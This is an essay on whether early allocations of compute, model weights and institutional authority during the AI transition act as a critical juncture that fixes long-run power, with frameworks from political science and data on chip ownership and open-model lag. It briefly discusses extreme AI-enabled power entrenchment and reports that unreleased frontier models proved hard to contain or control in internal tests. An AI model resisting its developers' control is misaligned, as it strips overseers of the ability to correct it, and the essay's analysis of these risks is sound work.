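# Critical Junctures in the AI Transition: Do Early Allocations of Power Decide the Long-Run Outcome?

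## The argument and where it comes from

In political science, a critical juncture is a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than before or after to affect some long-run outcome. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect the AI transition to be such a period. They define the transition as the years in which AI goes from assisting human work to doing most of the work that matters economically and militarily. They argue that whoever holds power over AI in those years may determine who holds power for a very long time afterwards, and that the same technology could lead to a different future if others held that power.

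Two hypothetical worlds have the same AI models, the same chips and the same cost of running the models. The models can do any intellectual task a person can do, a level of ability researchers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In one world, a single company has the only copies of the best models. In the other, five governments each have a copy and the machines to run it.

In the company's world, the outcome depends heavily on what the company and its government do next. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, describes the possibilities. If AI progress accelerates enough, the first developer could gain so large a lead that it becomes a de facto world government. It could choose to give up that power by publishing the models or handing them to political leaders. The company's government could also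 seize the project, since it starts with far more force and can watch what the company does. In the world of five governments, no single holder can decide whether to keep or give up such power. Each can resist an attempt by another to take over, though the five might also go to war or strike a bargain that shuts everyone else out. Forethought's recommendations are tentative, and the world-government outcome depends on an acceleration that is fast, sustained and concentrated in one project.

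Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) built eight scenarios around much the same contrast in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They combined two degrees of centralisation (one developer or many) with four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or AGI development halts. After 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, they called the degree of centralisation "a crucial determinant" of the outcome. However, they included all four outcomes under both degrees of centralisation and chose scenarios for impact rather than probability, so the exercise illustrates the claim without testing it.

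### Long calm and short upheaval

Political scientists developed the idea of a critical juncture mainly within historical institutionalism, a school that took shape in the 1990s and traces present institutions to causes in the distant past. In *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia counts organisations, formal rules, public policies and whole political regimes as institutions.

Many explanations in the school describe institutional change in two phases. For long stretches, institutions reproduce themselves and change little. Then, during a brief phase of flux, much more is possible, and the choices people make close off alternatives and start another long stretch of stability. Not everyone in the school accepts this as the normal pattern, and some of its members study institutions that change slowly, by accretion and drift. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture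 Research*, trace the two-phase picture to Max Weber's image of historical "switchmen" who select the tracks along which action runs. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, find an early example in Karl Polanyi's 1944 study of the rise of the market economy, with its "critical periods" and the "connecting stretches of time" between them.

The research tradition began with *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, in which Lipset and Rokkan (1967) set out to explain why the countries of western Europe had such different party systems. They traced the differences to three conflicts, each of which could go one of two ways. During the Reformation, the state either took control of a national church or allied with Rome. After 1789, the conflict was over who would run mass education. In the early Industrial Revolution, national leaders sided with either landed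 or urban interests. The possible combinations of outcomes give eight types of political alignment. Lipset and Rokkan observed that the party systems of the 1960s still reflected, "with few but significant exceptions", the social divisions of the 1920s, and that in many countries the parties were older than most of the voters.

Collier and Collier (1991), in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, turned this kind of explanation into a template. They studied eight Latin American countries that had to find a place in politics for a new mass labour movement. The state led this process in some countries and a political party led it in others, and the two routes produced different kinds of regime. The template starts with the conditions before the juncture and the crisis that sets it off. It then separates the mechanisms that produce a legacy from those that sustain it, and it includes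 the legacy's end, which they think must come at some point. Some writers on AI, by contrast, expect effects that last for a large part of civilisation's future.

Political scientists borrowed from economics to explain why an outcome can outlast its causes. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the layout of the typewriter keyboard to introduce path dependence, in which remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome of a sequence of economic changes. Railways are a simpler example. According to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new lines have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect with, even when their engineers favoured another, because trains can then run straight through. Once the track is down, a railway has little reason to convert unless its neighbours convert too. David listed three conditions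 for path dependence: parts that have to fit together, a technique that becomes more advantageous as more people use it, and investments that are hard to undo. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur developed the second condition, which he called increasing returns. Each adoption of a technology makes the next one more attractive, so a small early lead can become permanent, even for a worse technology. Douglass North then applied path dependence to institutions.

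Capoccia and Kelemen had a reservation about political scientists borrowing from economics. In the economists' accounts, many small, accidental events add up to a result, whereas in politics a few people's decisions often matter far more than everyone else's. Those who apply the idea of critical junctures to AI mostly agree with them, and write about a handful of companies and governments with enormous resources. They keep the economists' explanation of why outcomes persist.

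### Compute, weights and the valleys

The three forms of power that matter most here are compute, model weights and institutional authority. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. It is physical and expensive, and the United States and China have most of it. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) put the two countries' combined share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at over 80 percent. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are expensive to train but cheap to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Institutional authority is the recognised right of bodies such as legislatures, courts, agencies and company boards to give binding orders about AI.

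One organisation can have any of these without the others. The company in the example might own its weights but rent its compute from another firm, and its government might have the legal right to order it to surrender the model. A power allocation is a full description of who holds what at a given time.

An end state is a long-run distribution of power that tends to maintain itself once reached. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a ball that may roll up and down hills and change speed and direction but eventually settles in a valley. Here, the ball's position represents the present allocation of power, and each valley floor represents an end state, such as lasting rule by a single country or a lasting balance among several. The basin of an end state is all the ground from which the ball rolls down to that floor, and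 a basin boundary is the ridge between two valleys.

A small push to a ball on the ridge can decide which valley it ends up in, but the same push far down the slope has no lasting effect. Two nearly identical allocations of power can therefore lead to very different futures if the ridge runs between them, and two very different allocations can lead to the same future if they start in the same valley. If the company's world and the governments' world both start in the same valley, they could differ greatly in the first year and still end up alike in the long run.

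The same landscape can illustrate the two-phase picture. In ordinary times, the ball lies low in a valley and moves little when people push it. At a juncture, a shock lifts it out of the valley or flattens the slopes around it, and for a while a push can take it somewhere new. An end state can also include recurring change. For MacAskill, a society that had settled into an endless cycle of boom and bust would count, like a ball that circles the valley floor without leaving it.

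### The four premises

Writers on AI have seldom set out the whole argument in one place. The following form is a reconstruction from pieces that different people hold:

1. The AI transition loosens the usual constraints on action for a short time.
2. More than one durable end state is possible.
3. Who holds power during that time affects which end state the world reaches.
4. Early allocations of power persist strongly enough to matter later.

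If all four premises are true, there is a window in which a feasible reallocation of power could still change the long-run outcome, and decisions about compute, weights and authority matter far more during that window than after it. The argument needs all four. If constraints do not loosen, the coming years are no better a time to act than any other. If only one long-run outcome is possible, it will occur whoever holds power. Even if several are possible, something other than who holds power, such as geography or the technology itself, might determine which one occurs. And if a government nationalises an AI company within a year, the company's early control of its models may have no lasting effect.

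Capoccia and Kelemen argue that the economic, cultural, ideological and organisational constraints on political action generally loosen during critical junctures. Powerful actors then have a wider range of plausible choices, and those choices can have much larger consequences. Nagar and Eaves apply the concept to AI. They start from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's people and pushed wages up by making labour scarce. Serfdom grew stronger in eastern Europe, where lords capped their workers' pay, while feudalism weakened in the west, where lords did not. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to be a similar shock, partly because the technology moves faster than the law. In their account, the shock magnifies existing differences between institutions, so the choices people make in the moment matter less than they do in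 Capoccia and Kelemen's.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) writes that humanity has come to "a critical juncture," but uses the term in the looser, everyday sense of a time for decision. Using the label this way is not evidence that the framework fits. According to *Introduction to Symposium on Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (2017), the framework offers hypotheses that may or may not fit a given situation, and researchers have to demonstrate the fit with care.

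Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, also from RAND, supports the claim that there is more than one durable end state with a formal model. The model has two competing economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, intensity of AI use and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use yields experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of assumptions and found two kinds of result. Either forces such as the spread of technology to rivals erode the lead, or the feedback is strong enough that even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance.

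The threshold in this model depends on the strength of the feedback, not the size of the lead. In terms of the ball, Sytsma's two results are closer to two landscapes than to two valleys in one landscape. With weak feedback, there is a single valley where the rivals converge. With strong feedback, there is a valley for each possible winner, and the early leader is already on its own side of the ridge. MacAskill describes end states in political terms, including a single dominant power and a balance of power that lasts because defence is so much easier than attack.

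Pavel and colleagues hold a version of the third premise, and Forethought's note on world government gives reasons for it. The note argues that a private developer would by default build AGI that obeys its chief executive or its corporate governance, leaving control with one person or with the largest shareholders. If several governments run the project together, the others can oppose one that turns authoritarian. The forum post *Will there be an AI hegemon?* also connects the outcome to speed. Its author expects American hegemony if the transition is fast enough, and thinks that a transition lasting decades would give China and middle-sized powers chances to improve their position.

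MacAskill makes the boldest case that an early distribution of power could persist, through mechanisms that include AI-enforced institutions, indefinitely long lives and a permanent advantage to defence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the more modest claim that early technical and governance decisions will shape the later course of AI. Its example is the difference between developers who publish their model weights, as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have done, and those who keep the weights and sell access, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The two practices already go with different forms of governance and different prospects for adoption. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap with the leader is small than by trying to stop the leader later.

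These claims about persistence differ greatly in strength. A choice about publishing model weights could shape an industry for twenty years and then stop mattering, which would support the modest claim but not MacAskill's. The fourth premise needs a claim of intermediate strength, that the effects of the early allocation last until the world enters an end state, which then maintains itself. The allocation itself does not have to last that long.

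## What makes a period a critical juncture

Whether the first premise holds depends on what counts as a critical juncture, and political scientists have more than one definition. The one that best suits the AI argument comes from a 2007 article by Capoccia and Kelemen, who define a critical juncture as a short period in which people's choices are unusually likely to affect a long-run outcome. The period must be short relative to the process it starts, and choices must be more likely to affect the outcome during it than before or after.

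### The unit of analysis

A period can be a critical juncture for one institution but not for another. A few years that remake a country's party system, for example, may leave its type of regime unchanged. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore ask anyone who claims to have found a juncture to name the unit of analysis, meaning the institution whose development they are studying. Many institutions stay the same through general upheaval, and a single institution can face a juncture while the rest of the country is calm.

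The claim that AI is a critical juncture is too vague to test on these terms because it doesn't specify what AI is a juncture for. If a company builds the first AGI, its board may have to decide within months what to do with the weights. Those months could be a juncture for the company even if its home country's constitution stayed the same. The four premises concern the distribution of power in the world as a whole, which is hard to study because there is only one world. Researchers usually compare several countries that faced a similar challenge, since one country may have made a choice that another only considered. For the whole world, they can only compare periods. In the volume that Collier and Munck edited in 2022, G. John Ikenberry compares the attempts of leading states to build an international order after 1815, 1919, 1945 and 1989.

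### Tipping points, shocks and rapid change

Capoccia and Kelemen think it sensible to treat a decade as a juncture if the outcome appears a century later, but not if it appears the next year. They note that the junctures Collier and Collier found in Latin America lasted between nine and twenty-three years. A period's absolute length also matters, because the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that old constraints will return or new ones will form, taking away the freedom that made the period critical. A fifty-year AI transition would give companies, courts and armies time to constrain one another, even though writers who expect AI to have effects for thousands of years could call it short by comparison.

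A tipping point comes when a slowly accumulating cause crosses a threshold and the outcome then changes fast. Acting just before the threshold might have prevented the change, but the probability of the outcome had been rising steadily, so unlike in a critical juncture, no short period stands out as the one in which choices mattered. Some accounts of AI dominance fit this description better than they fit a juncture, including Sytsma's model, in which a leader's advantage can compound. If that advantage had grown smoothly for two decades, even a dramatic year in which rivals lost the ability to catch up would be a tipping point.

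A critical juncture is also distinct from the shock that sets it off. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, use the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks were the shock, and the critical juncture, if there was one, was the major innovation in American law that followed. Not every shock leads to a juncture. The Great Depression did not directly contribute to the labour politics that Collier and Collier studied. The protests of 1968 were most explosive in France, but according to Sidney Tarrow's chapter in Collier and Munck's volume, they left more lasting marks in Italy and the United States. The release of a model that could do any intellectual task would also be a shock, and a juncture might or might not follow.

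Ordinary rapid change is harder to distinguish from a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen illustrate the difference with an example from European law. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can rely on in national courts, and that it overrides conflicting national law. The European Union's legal order could not have developed without these doctrines, but Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that the rulings were a critical juncture. National courts and governments accepted the doctrines only gradually, up to 1979. The court also had a lasting interest in establishing them and a steady supply of cases, so it might well have established them later if it had not done so in 1963 and 1964.

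They instead identify the critical juncture as the drafting of Article 177 of the 1958 Treaty of Rome, which lets national courts refer questions of European law to the European court. A low-level German customs official had suggested the provision, the negotiators could easily have left it out, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. It brought the court a flow of cases, gave national judges an ally in their domestic battles, and gave litigants a new way to fight national policies. Each group's use of the procedure encouraged the others.

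The same comparison applies to AI companies. When several developers are close behind one another, the first to reach a new level of ability is in the position of the court in 1963. Its achievement may be a landmark and still make little difference to the long run, because a rival would soon have done the same. An obscure contract clause about who may copy the model's weights could matter more.

### Near misses

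If several outcomes are possible during a juncture, one of them is a return to how things were. Capoccia and Kelemen call such cases near misses and count them as junctures. Capoccia's study of interwar European democracies includes countries where governing elites fended off a breakdown as well as countries where democracy collapsed. If he had studied only the collapses, he could not have told which decisions made the difference. In the AI transition, a near miss might be governments seriously debating a plan to put the largest data centres under international control and narrowly rejecting it.

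Other scholars would not call a period a critical juncture if nothing changed. Collier and Collier's 1991 definition required significant change, and Collier and Munck write, "no legacy, no critical juncture." Their rule helps prevent scholars from finding junctures everywhere. But it would also mean that no one could judge the AI argument's first premise, that the transition is a juncture, before settling its fourth, that the effects last. Under Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, one can ask whether constraints have loosened without knowing the outcome. The two premises still overlap, because a choice can affect a distant outcome only if its effects last that long.

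### Powerful people and prior conditions

To illustrate increasing returns, Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Chance events, such as a dog running out, give one side a lead, and soon everyone drives on it. Capoccia and Kelemen reply with the history of European traffic. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to countries including Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany and Poland. They tell researchers to look for the influential people and work out what each of them could have done, because drivers had little influence on the outcome.

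Their model case is Henry Ashby Turner's book on January 1933, the month before Hitler became chancellor of Germany. Turner thought that a military regime was still possible by then, but a return to full democracy was not. He identified about a dozen men whose decisions mattered, searched the documents for evidence that powerful interests had steered them, and concluded that they had been free to decide as they liked. He also argued that a different decision would have changed the result, because the army could control public order, much of it was hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. A claim that choice mattered must show both that the people concerned had another real option and that it would have led to a different outcome.

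Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, separates two kinds of cause that such accounts tend to conflate. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what people can do. Productive conditions operate while the constraints are loose and determine the outcome in each case. In Germany, the general crisis was the permissive condition, because the same dozen men could not have decided so much in calmer times. Their decisions were the productive condition. The first premise of the AI argument asserts a permissive condition, and the third names a productive one, the allocation of power. Evidence for one premise does not settle the other, since AI could disrupt every institution and the outcome could still depend on geography rather than on who held power.

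García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, look for both roles within a single event. An event is permissive to the extent that the outcome would not have happened without it, and productive to the extent that it starts a chain of events leading to the outcome. It counts as critical only if one of these relations holds in well over 50 percent of possible versions of history and the other in well above zero percent. It must also be contingent, meaning that a well-specified theory would not have predicted it. This last condition would exclude much of what people say about AI. If the country with the most chips ends up dominant, and everyone had expected it to, no critical event explains the result, however important the chips were.

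Some scholars dispute that surprise or free choice belongs in the definition. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons argued in *Informative Regress* (2010) that researchers should look for critical antecedents, differences between cases that exist before a shared juncture and combine with people's choices to produce the outcome. Collier and Munck find an example in the Latin American study. Before the state or a party brought labour into politics, landowners in some countries had begun to lose control of the peasantry, while in others they held it firmly. These differences matched, to a substantial degree, the forms that the juncture later took. Scholars who favour such explanations add that they generalise better, because a theory about landowners can apply to many countries, while a theory about one general's thinking cannot.

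Capoccia replies that prior conditions often leave the outcome open. Demand for parliamentary reform existed in Britain from the middle of the eighteenth century, but Parliament passed the Reform Act only in 1832. Thomas Ertman gives much of the credit to personal choices by Peel and Wellington. Stathis Kalyvas found that France had the right conditions for a Catholic political party but never got one. Where such parties did form, they were a by-product of moves that the Church and conservative politicians each made against anticlerical liberals, and neither had wanted them.

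Rachel Beatty Riedl and Kenneth Roberts, in Collier and Munck's volume, treat the relative weight of choice and prior conditions as an empirical question. They call a juncture generative when choice plays the greater part and activating when prior conditions do. This seems the right way to approach AI, where the distinction has practical consequences. Persuading the right president or chief executive at the right moment would matter a great deal in a generative juncture but would come too late in an activating one. Anyone who wanted a different outcome from an activating juncture would have to change the conditions beforehand.

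The AI argument involves both structure and choice. For a minister who takes office in the middle of the transition, the existing distribution of chips and data centres is a prior condition. Yet earlier ministers and executives helped to create it when they subsidised factories, restricted exports or signed contracts. Even if structure matters more than choice during the transition itself, the argument can still hold, provided that somebody could feasibly have changed the structure earlier. In that case, the critical juncture would begin before the most dramatic events.

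### The criticalness score

Historians who agree about an outcome often disagree about which period was decisive, and each may have a convincing case. Capoccia and Kelemen offer a formula to show what such disputes are about:

Criticalness = [(P₂ − P₁) / (1 − ln P₂)] × ln(T₂ / T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome immediately before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability just afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture, T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. The part in square brackets grows with the jump in probability and with how close to certain the outcome has become. The other part grows as T₁ gets shorter relative to T₂. Capoccia and Kelemen take the logarithm because otherwise junctures in the remote past would get the highest scores even if they had barely changed the probability of the outcome. When T₁ is longer than T₂,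 an increase in probability yields a negative score, and they do not count the period as a juncture for that outcome.

These are some worked values for a juncture of five years:

| Probability before (P₁) | Probability after (P₂) | Years to the outcome (T₂) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 50 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 50 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 5,000 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 5,000 | 0.84 |

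In the first row, the jump of 0.5 divided by 1.51 is 0.33, and multiplying this by the logarithm of 50/5, which is 2.30, gives a score of 0.76. The second row has the same dates but a much smaller jump. Capoccia and Kelemen use these two pairs of probabilities to explain why a decision made years before an event can be more critical than one made hours before it, when the outcome was already likely.

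The third row could describe a near miss. Suppose a democracy has a 0.9 chance of surviving, a crisis cuts that chance to 0.4, and the government's response restores it to 0.9. Comparing the chances before and after would show no change, but the episode shows up in the formula because P₁ is the lowest chance during the crisis.

The fourth row differs from the first only in the date of the outcome, but its score is three times as high. The fifth row has half the first row's jump in probability and still scores higher. Anyone who believes that the AI transition will shape the next five thousand years can therefore reach a very high score with modest evidence about the transition itself, since nearly all of that score comes from the belief about duration.

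That belief is also the hardest part to defend, because the table holds P₂ fixed as the outcome moves further into the future, while in practice P₂ depends on how far away the outcome is. Collier and Munck point out that when a legacy has to reproduce itself step by step, its chance of surviving every step falls quickly, even if each step is very likely to succeed. An arrangement with a 99 percent chance of lasting through any given decade has about a 95 percent chance of lasting fifty years, but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five thousand. Keeping P₂ at 0.6 with 5,000 in the formula therefore requires a reason to think that the arrangement becomes almost impossible to dislodge. MacAskill tries to supply one with his AI-enforced institutions and permanent advantage to defence.

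Claims about the very long run are also hard to support with evidence. Capoccia and Kelemen endorse a rule for counterfactual history that excludes comparisons over periods so long that other things could not plausibly have stayed equal. Turner could say with some confidence what a military government would have meant for Germany in 1933, but nobody can do the same for the year 7000 unless an end state really does keep everything else constant.

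Capoccia and Kelemen call the formula a "heuristic device" and acknowledge that it is hard to assign exact probabilities to historical outcomes. They do not want historians to calculate scores with it. A score would mean even less for the AI transition, where P₁ and P₂ are guesses about the future.

### Which institutions AI unsettles

In May 2026, Nagar and Eaves gave four reasons to expect AI to make institutions diverge. They follow Acemoglu and Robinson, who define a critical juncture as a major event or set of factors that disrupts the balance of power in a country. That is closer to what Collier and Munck would call a shock. We therefore need to check whether each of Nagar and Eaves's reasons implies that someone's choices will matter more, and whose.

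One reason to consider this period a critical juncture is the range of sectors that AI affects. AI may transform software engineering but change medicine much less, because so much of medicine depends on dealings between people. Countries will adapt their institutions to suit the industries they depend on. A country whose manual workers supply the AI boom, for example, might promote those trades. These changes affect companies and professions directly, and states through their economic interests, but they have little bearing on the international order. They are also weak evidence that constraints have loosened. A university that has to abandon the take-home essay is under pressure to change, but that doesn't mean it has many futures to choose from.

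The next reason is that the technology changes faster than the law. Nagar and Eaves cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for the finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has doubled every seven months. Meanwhile, laws written before AI still apply by default. Nagar and Eaves describe a 2024 study of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringements but left up those reported as privacy violations, because specific laws covered only copyright. China had passed rules against deepfakes in 2022, though officials often applied them poorly.

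This reason applies to states and the companies under their jurisdiction. It gives the first premise some support, since a company has more freedom where no law applies than it would in a settled industry. But the platforms were following a copyright law written without deepfakes in mind, so in that case the old structure still determined the outcome.

Of these reasons, unequal access bears most directly on the international order. Most countries lack the chips and energy to train the most advanced models, and 2.2 billion people are not online. Nagar and Eaves can imagine some governments building agencies to regulate superhuman AI while others are still extending the internet. In Slater and Simmons's terms, this inequality is a critical antecedent. It would widen the options of the United States and China and could narrow those of nearly everyone else, so whether constraints loosen depends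 on the country.

Finally, governments disagree about what AI is, whereas in 2020 few doubted that COVID-19 was an infectious disease. The United Arab Emirates sees AI as a way to industrialise and has appointed a minister for it, Britain has set up an AI Security Institute out of concern about large-scale harms, and other governments expect mostly disruption to jobs. This reason comes closest to Capoccia and Kelemen's idea of a juncture, because policymakers can change their minds. There is a precedent in the economic crises of the 1930s and 1970s. Mark Blyth argues, in Capoccia's summary, that the group that persuaded others what kind of crisis they were in also got to choose the remedy. That group was the state in the 1930s and business in the 1970s.

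This leads Nagar and Eaves to their own view that the faster AI capabilities develop and the more concentrated they are, the more institutions around the world will diverge. If progress is slow and the technology spreads widely, they expect something like the response to the internet, with international standards and retraining programmes. Their rule is plausible, but it is about how different institutions become, while the first premise is about how much freedom people have to shape them. A fast and concentrated transition might give a few presidents and chief executives great freedom while leaving other governments with almost none. Institutions would then diverge widely even though most of the people running them had little say.

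Establishing the first premise requires showing whose room for manoeuvre grows during the transition, which options they have that their predecessors lacked, and why those options should later disappear. The case is strongest for companies working where no law yet applies and for governments that are still undecided. It is much weaker for the international order, where Nagar and Eaves document unequal starting positions that would exist with or without a juncture. The claim that the options will disappear has been examined least. If governments could redistribute compute and authority as easily in 2060 as in 2030, the years of the transition would not be critical in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense, even if a great deal happened in them.

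## What is being allocated: compute, weights and institutional authority

Whether power over AI becomes harder to redistribute depends partly on whether it comes from model weights, compute or institutional authority. Someone can copy model weights overnight, but not a data centre, and a court can cancel a minister's order a month later.

### Power in law and power in fact

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this to AI, defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. A company that can refuse a customer may be unable to refuse a court, so on either definition, describing power requires knowing both who owns what and what an owner could get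 done if a particular opponent objected.

Stead and Hobbs use their definition to describe an extreme case with three parts. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, perhaps because they alone have the best models or enough hardware, or because a developer shares its models widely but captures nearly all the profit. A lead in models could build up gradually, widen suddenly if AI begins to improve itself, or change hands at once if someone hacks or seizes a system. Second, they use this power to disempower most people politically, economically, militarily or by controlling what they know. Third, the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Rulers have always depended on generals, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate, and Stead and Hobbs worry that loyal AI systems could replace them.

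Figures on who holds chips and models today are evidence only about the acquisition of power. A company with 90% of the world's AI chips would have acquired a great deal of power, but it might never use that power against most people and might lose it within a few years. The argument's fourth premise is about entrenchment, which needs separate evidence.

Power can come from rules (de jure power) or from resources, force or organisation (de facto power). OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week.

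Compute, weights and institutional authority differ in ways that affect how long anyone can keep them:

| | Compute | Weights | Institutional authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be copied? | No. Someone has to make more chips. | Yes, at almost no cost. | No, but several bodies can have authority over the same matter. |
| How fast does it lose value? | A share shrinks whenever others add chips faster than its holder does. | A model's lead over public rivals lasts months. | The right to give orders can last for generations, but a single order may last weeks. |
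| Who can take it away? | The local government, or the owner if the user rents. Suppliers can refuse replacements. | A thief or a leak can end exclusive possession. Nobody can reliably recall copies. | Courts, legislatures, voters or shareholders, and anyone able to disobey safely. |
| Can it be turned into the other two? | Into weights, through training. Into authority only indirectly. | Into compute, through sales. Into influence over governments that need the model. | Into either, through licences, purchases or compulsion, if the holders obey. |

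### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It measures compute in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Around three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designs itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

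Because all five are American, American companies own at least 71 percent of the compute that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts Chinese customers as a single group, so the data show less about who holds power within China. The owner's nationality also doesn't determine which government has authority over a data centre. If an American company builds one abroad, the host government can inspect it, tax it or cut off its electricity.

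Stead and Hobbs give a higher figure, saying that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two thirds of AI compute. If Epoch AI's count is also right, that would leave less than 5 percent for Meta and Oracle together. The two figures may measure different things, and Epoch AI's is better documented.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers, the companies with the most advanced models, do not own the chips they train and run them on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents some of its compute from Google, which also develops competing models. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI get theirs from their parent companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A developer that rents chips controls them only while the contract lasts and the owner honours it. A lab inside a larger company can lose chips to another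 division whenever the parent's management decides.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers probably don't use most of the world's AI compute, either. The cloud companies could therefore shift the present allocation among developers without waiting for new chips, by giving a favoured developer much more compute, though they would have to turn away other customers.

The supply of new chips is more concentrated than their ownership. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Nvidia can decide who gets scarce chips first, but it also depends on its buyers. According to company disclosures that Epoch AI uses in its estimates, Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half its data-centre revenue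 between 2024 and 2026.

### How a share of compute shrinks

A chip can work for years while its owner's share of the world's compute falls. Suppose the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, from 100 units to 250, and a company with 30 units buys nothing. Its share falls from 30 percent to 12 percent. After a second year of the same growth, the stock is 625 units and the company's share is below 5 percent. To keep its 30 percent share through the first year, the company would have to buy 45 of the 150 new units.

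The five American companies raised their share because they bought faster than everyone else. If they had bought nothing after early 2024 and the stock had grown 2.5-fold a year, their share would have fallen to about 13 percent by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Their hold on compute depends on whether they can keep spending at that rate and whether Nvidia and TSMC keep supplying them.

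Compute is therefore a poor asset to seize once and keep. A government that nationalised every data centre in its territory might gain a large share of compute at first, but with growth that fast it would lose most of that share within two years unless it could also obtain new chips.

### How long a model stays ahead

Unlike compute, weights can be stolen by copying. If a thief copied OpenAI's newest weights, OpenAI would still have its model but would no longer be the only holder. Recovering one stolen copy would not help much, because the thief could have made others. The thief would need enough compute to run the model, so a government with large data centres would gain far more from the theft than a criminal gang would.

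A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up exclusive possession of them. Anyone with a copy can keep running the model after the developer changes its mind, goes bankrupt or is ordered to stop. But the copy does not improve by itself, and it loses value as newer models appear. Users without their own chips also have to rent them, and *The Epoch Brief* reports that demand for model output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

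Exclusive possession usually ends because a rival trains an equally good model. One way to estimate how long that takes is to compare the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Estimates of the lag range from about two months to ten:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of model ability. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025.
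- *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has the lag falling from nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, to between two and three and a half months.
- *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models on 17 tests. It puts the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private.

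The private tests may be more realistic, since developers can't prepare their models for questions they haven't seen. The trend is less clear, because the gap is widest in December 2024 in the Artificial Analysis scores but narrowest around January 2025 in the LessWrong post, when DeepSeek released its next model, R1. A single release can evidently change the lag by months, and the measured lag also depends on the test.

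*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects newsletter, 2026) suggests that closed developers might pull further ahead of open ones because they may be able to train directly on feedback from their own users, which the publisher of a downloadable model may never see. It expects the long-run gap to depend more on economics than on technical ability, because developers need revenue to pay for the next model.

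All these comparisons use publicly available models. Anthropic and OpenAI also have far more powerful unreleased models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The lag behind the best existing models must therefore be longer than published estimates, though outsiders cannot measure it.

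Some people in both companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. If the companies keep their best models to themselves, they could have sole use of abilities that governments and competitors have not been able to assess. But Mills's sources also say that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. On Stead and Hobbs's definition, a company that holds the only copy of a model but cannot make it do what the company wants has less power than having the model suggests.

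### The Pentagon and Anthropic

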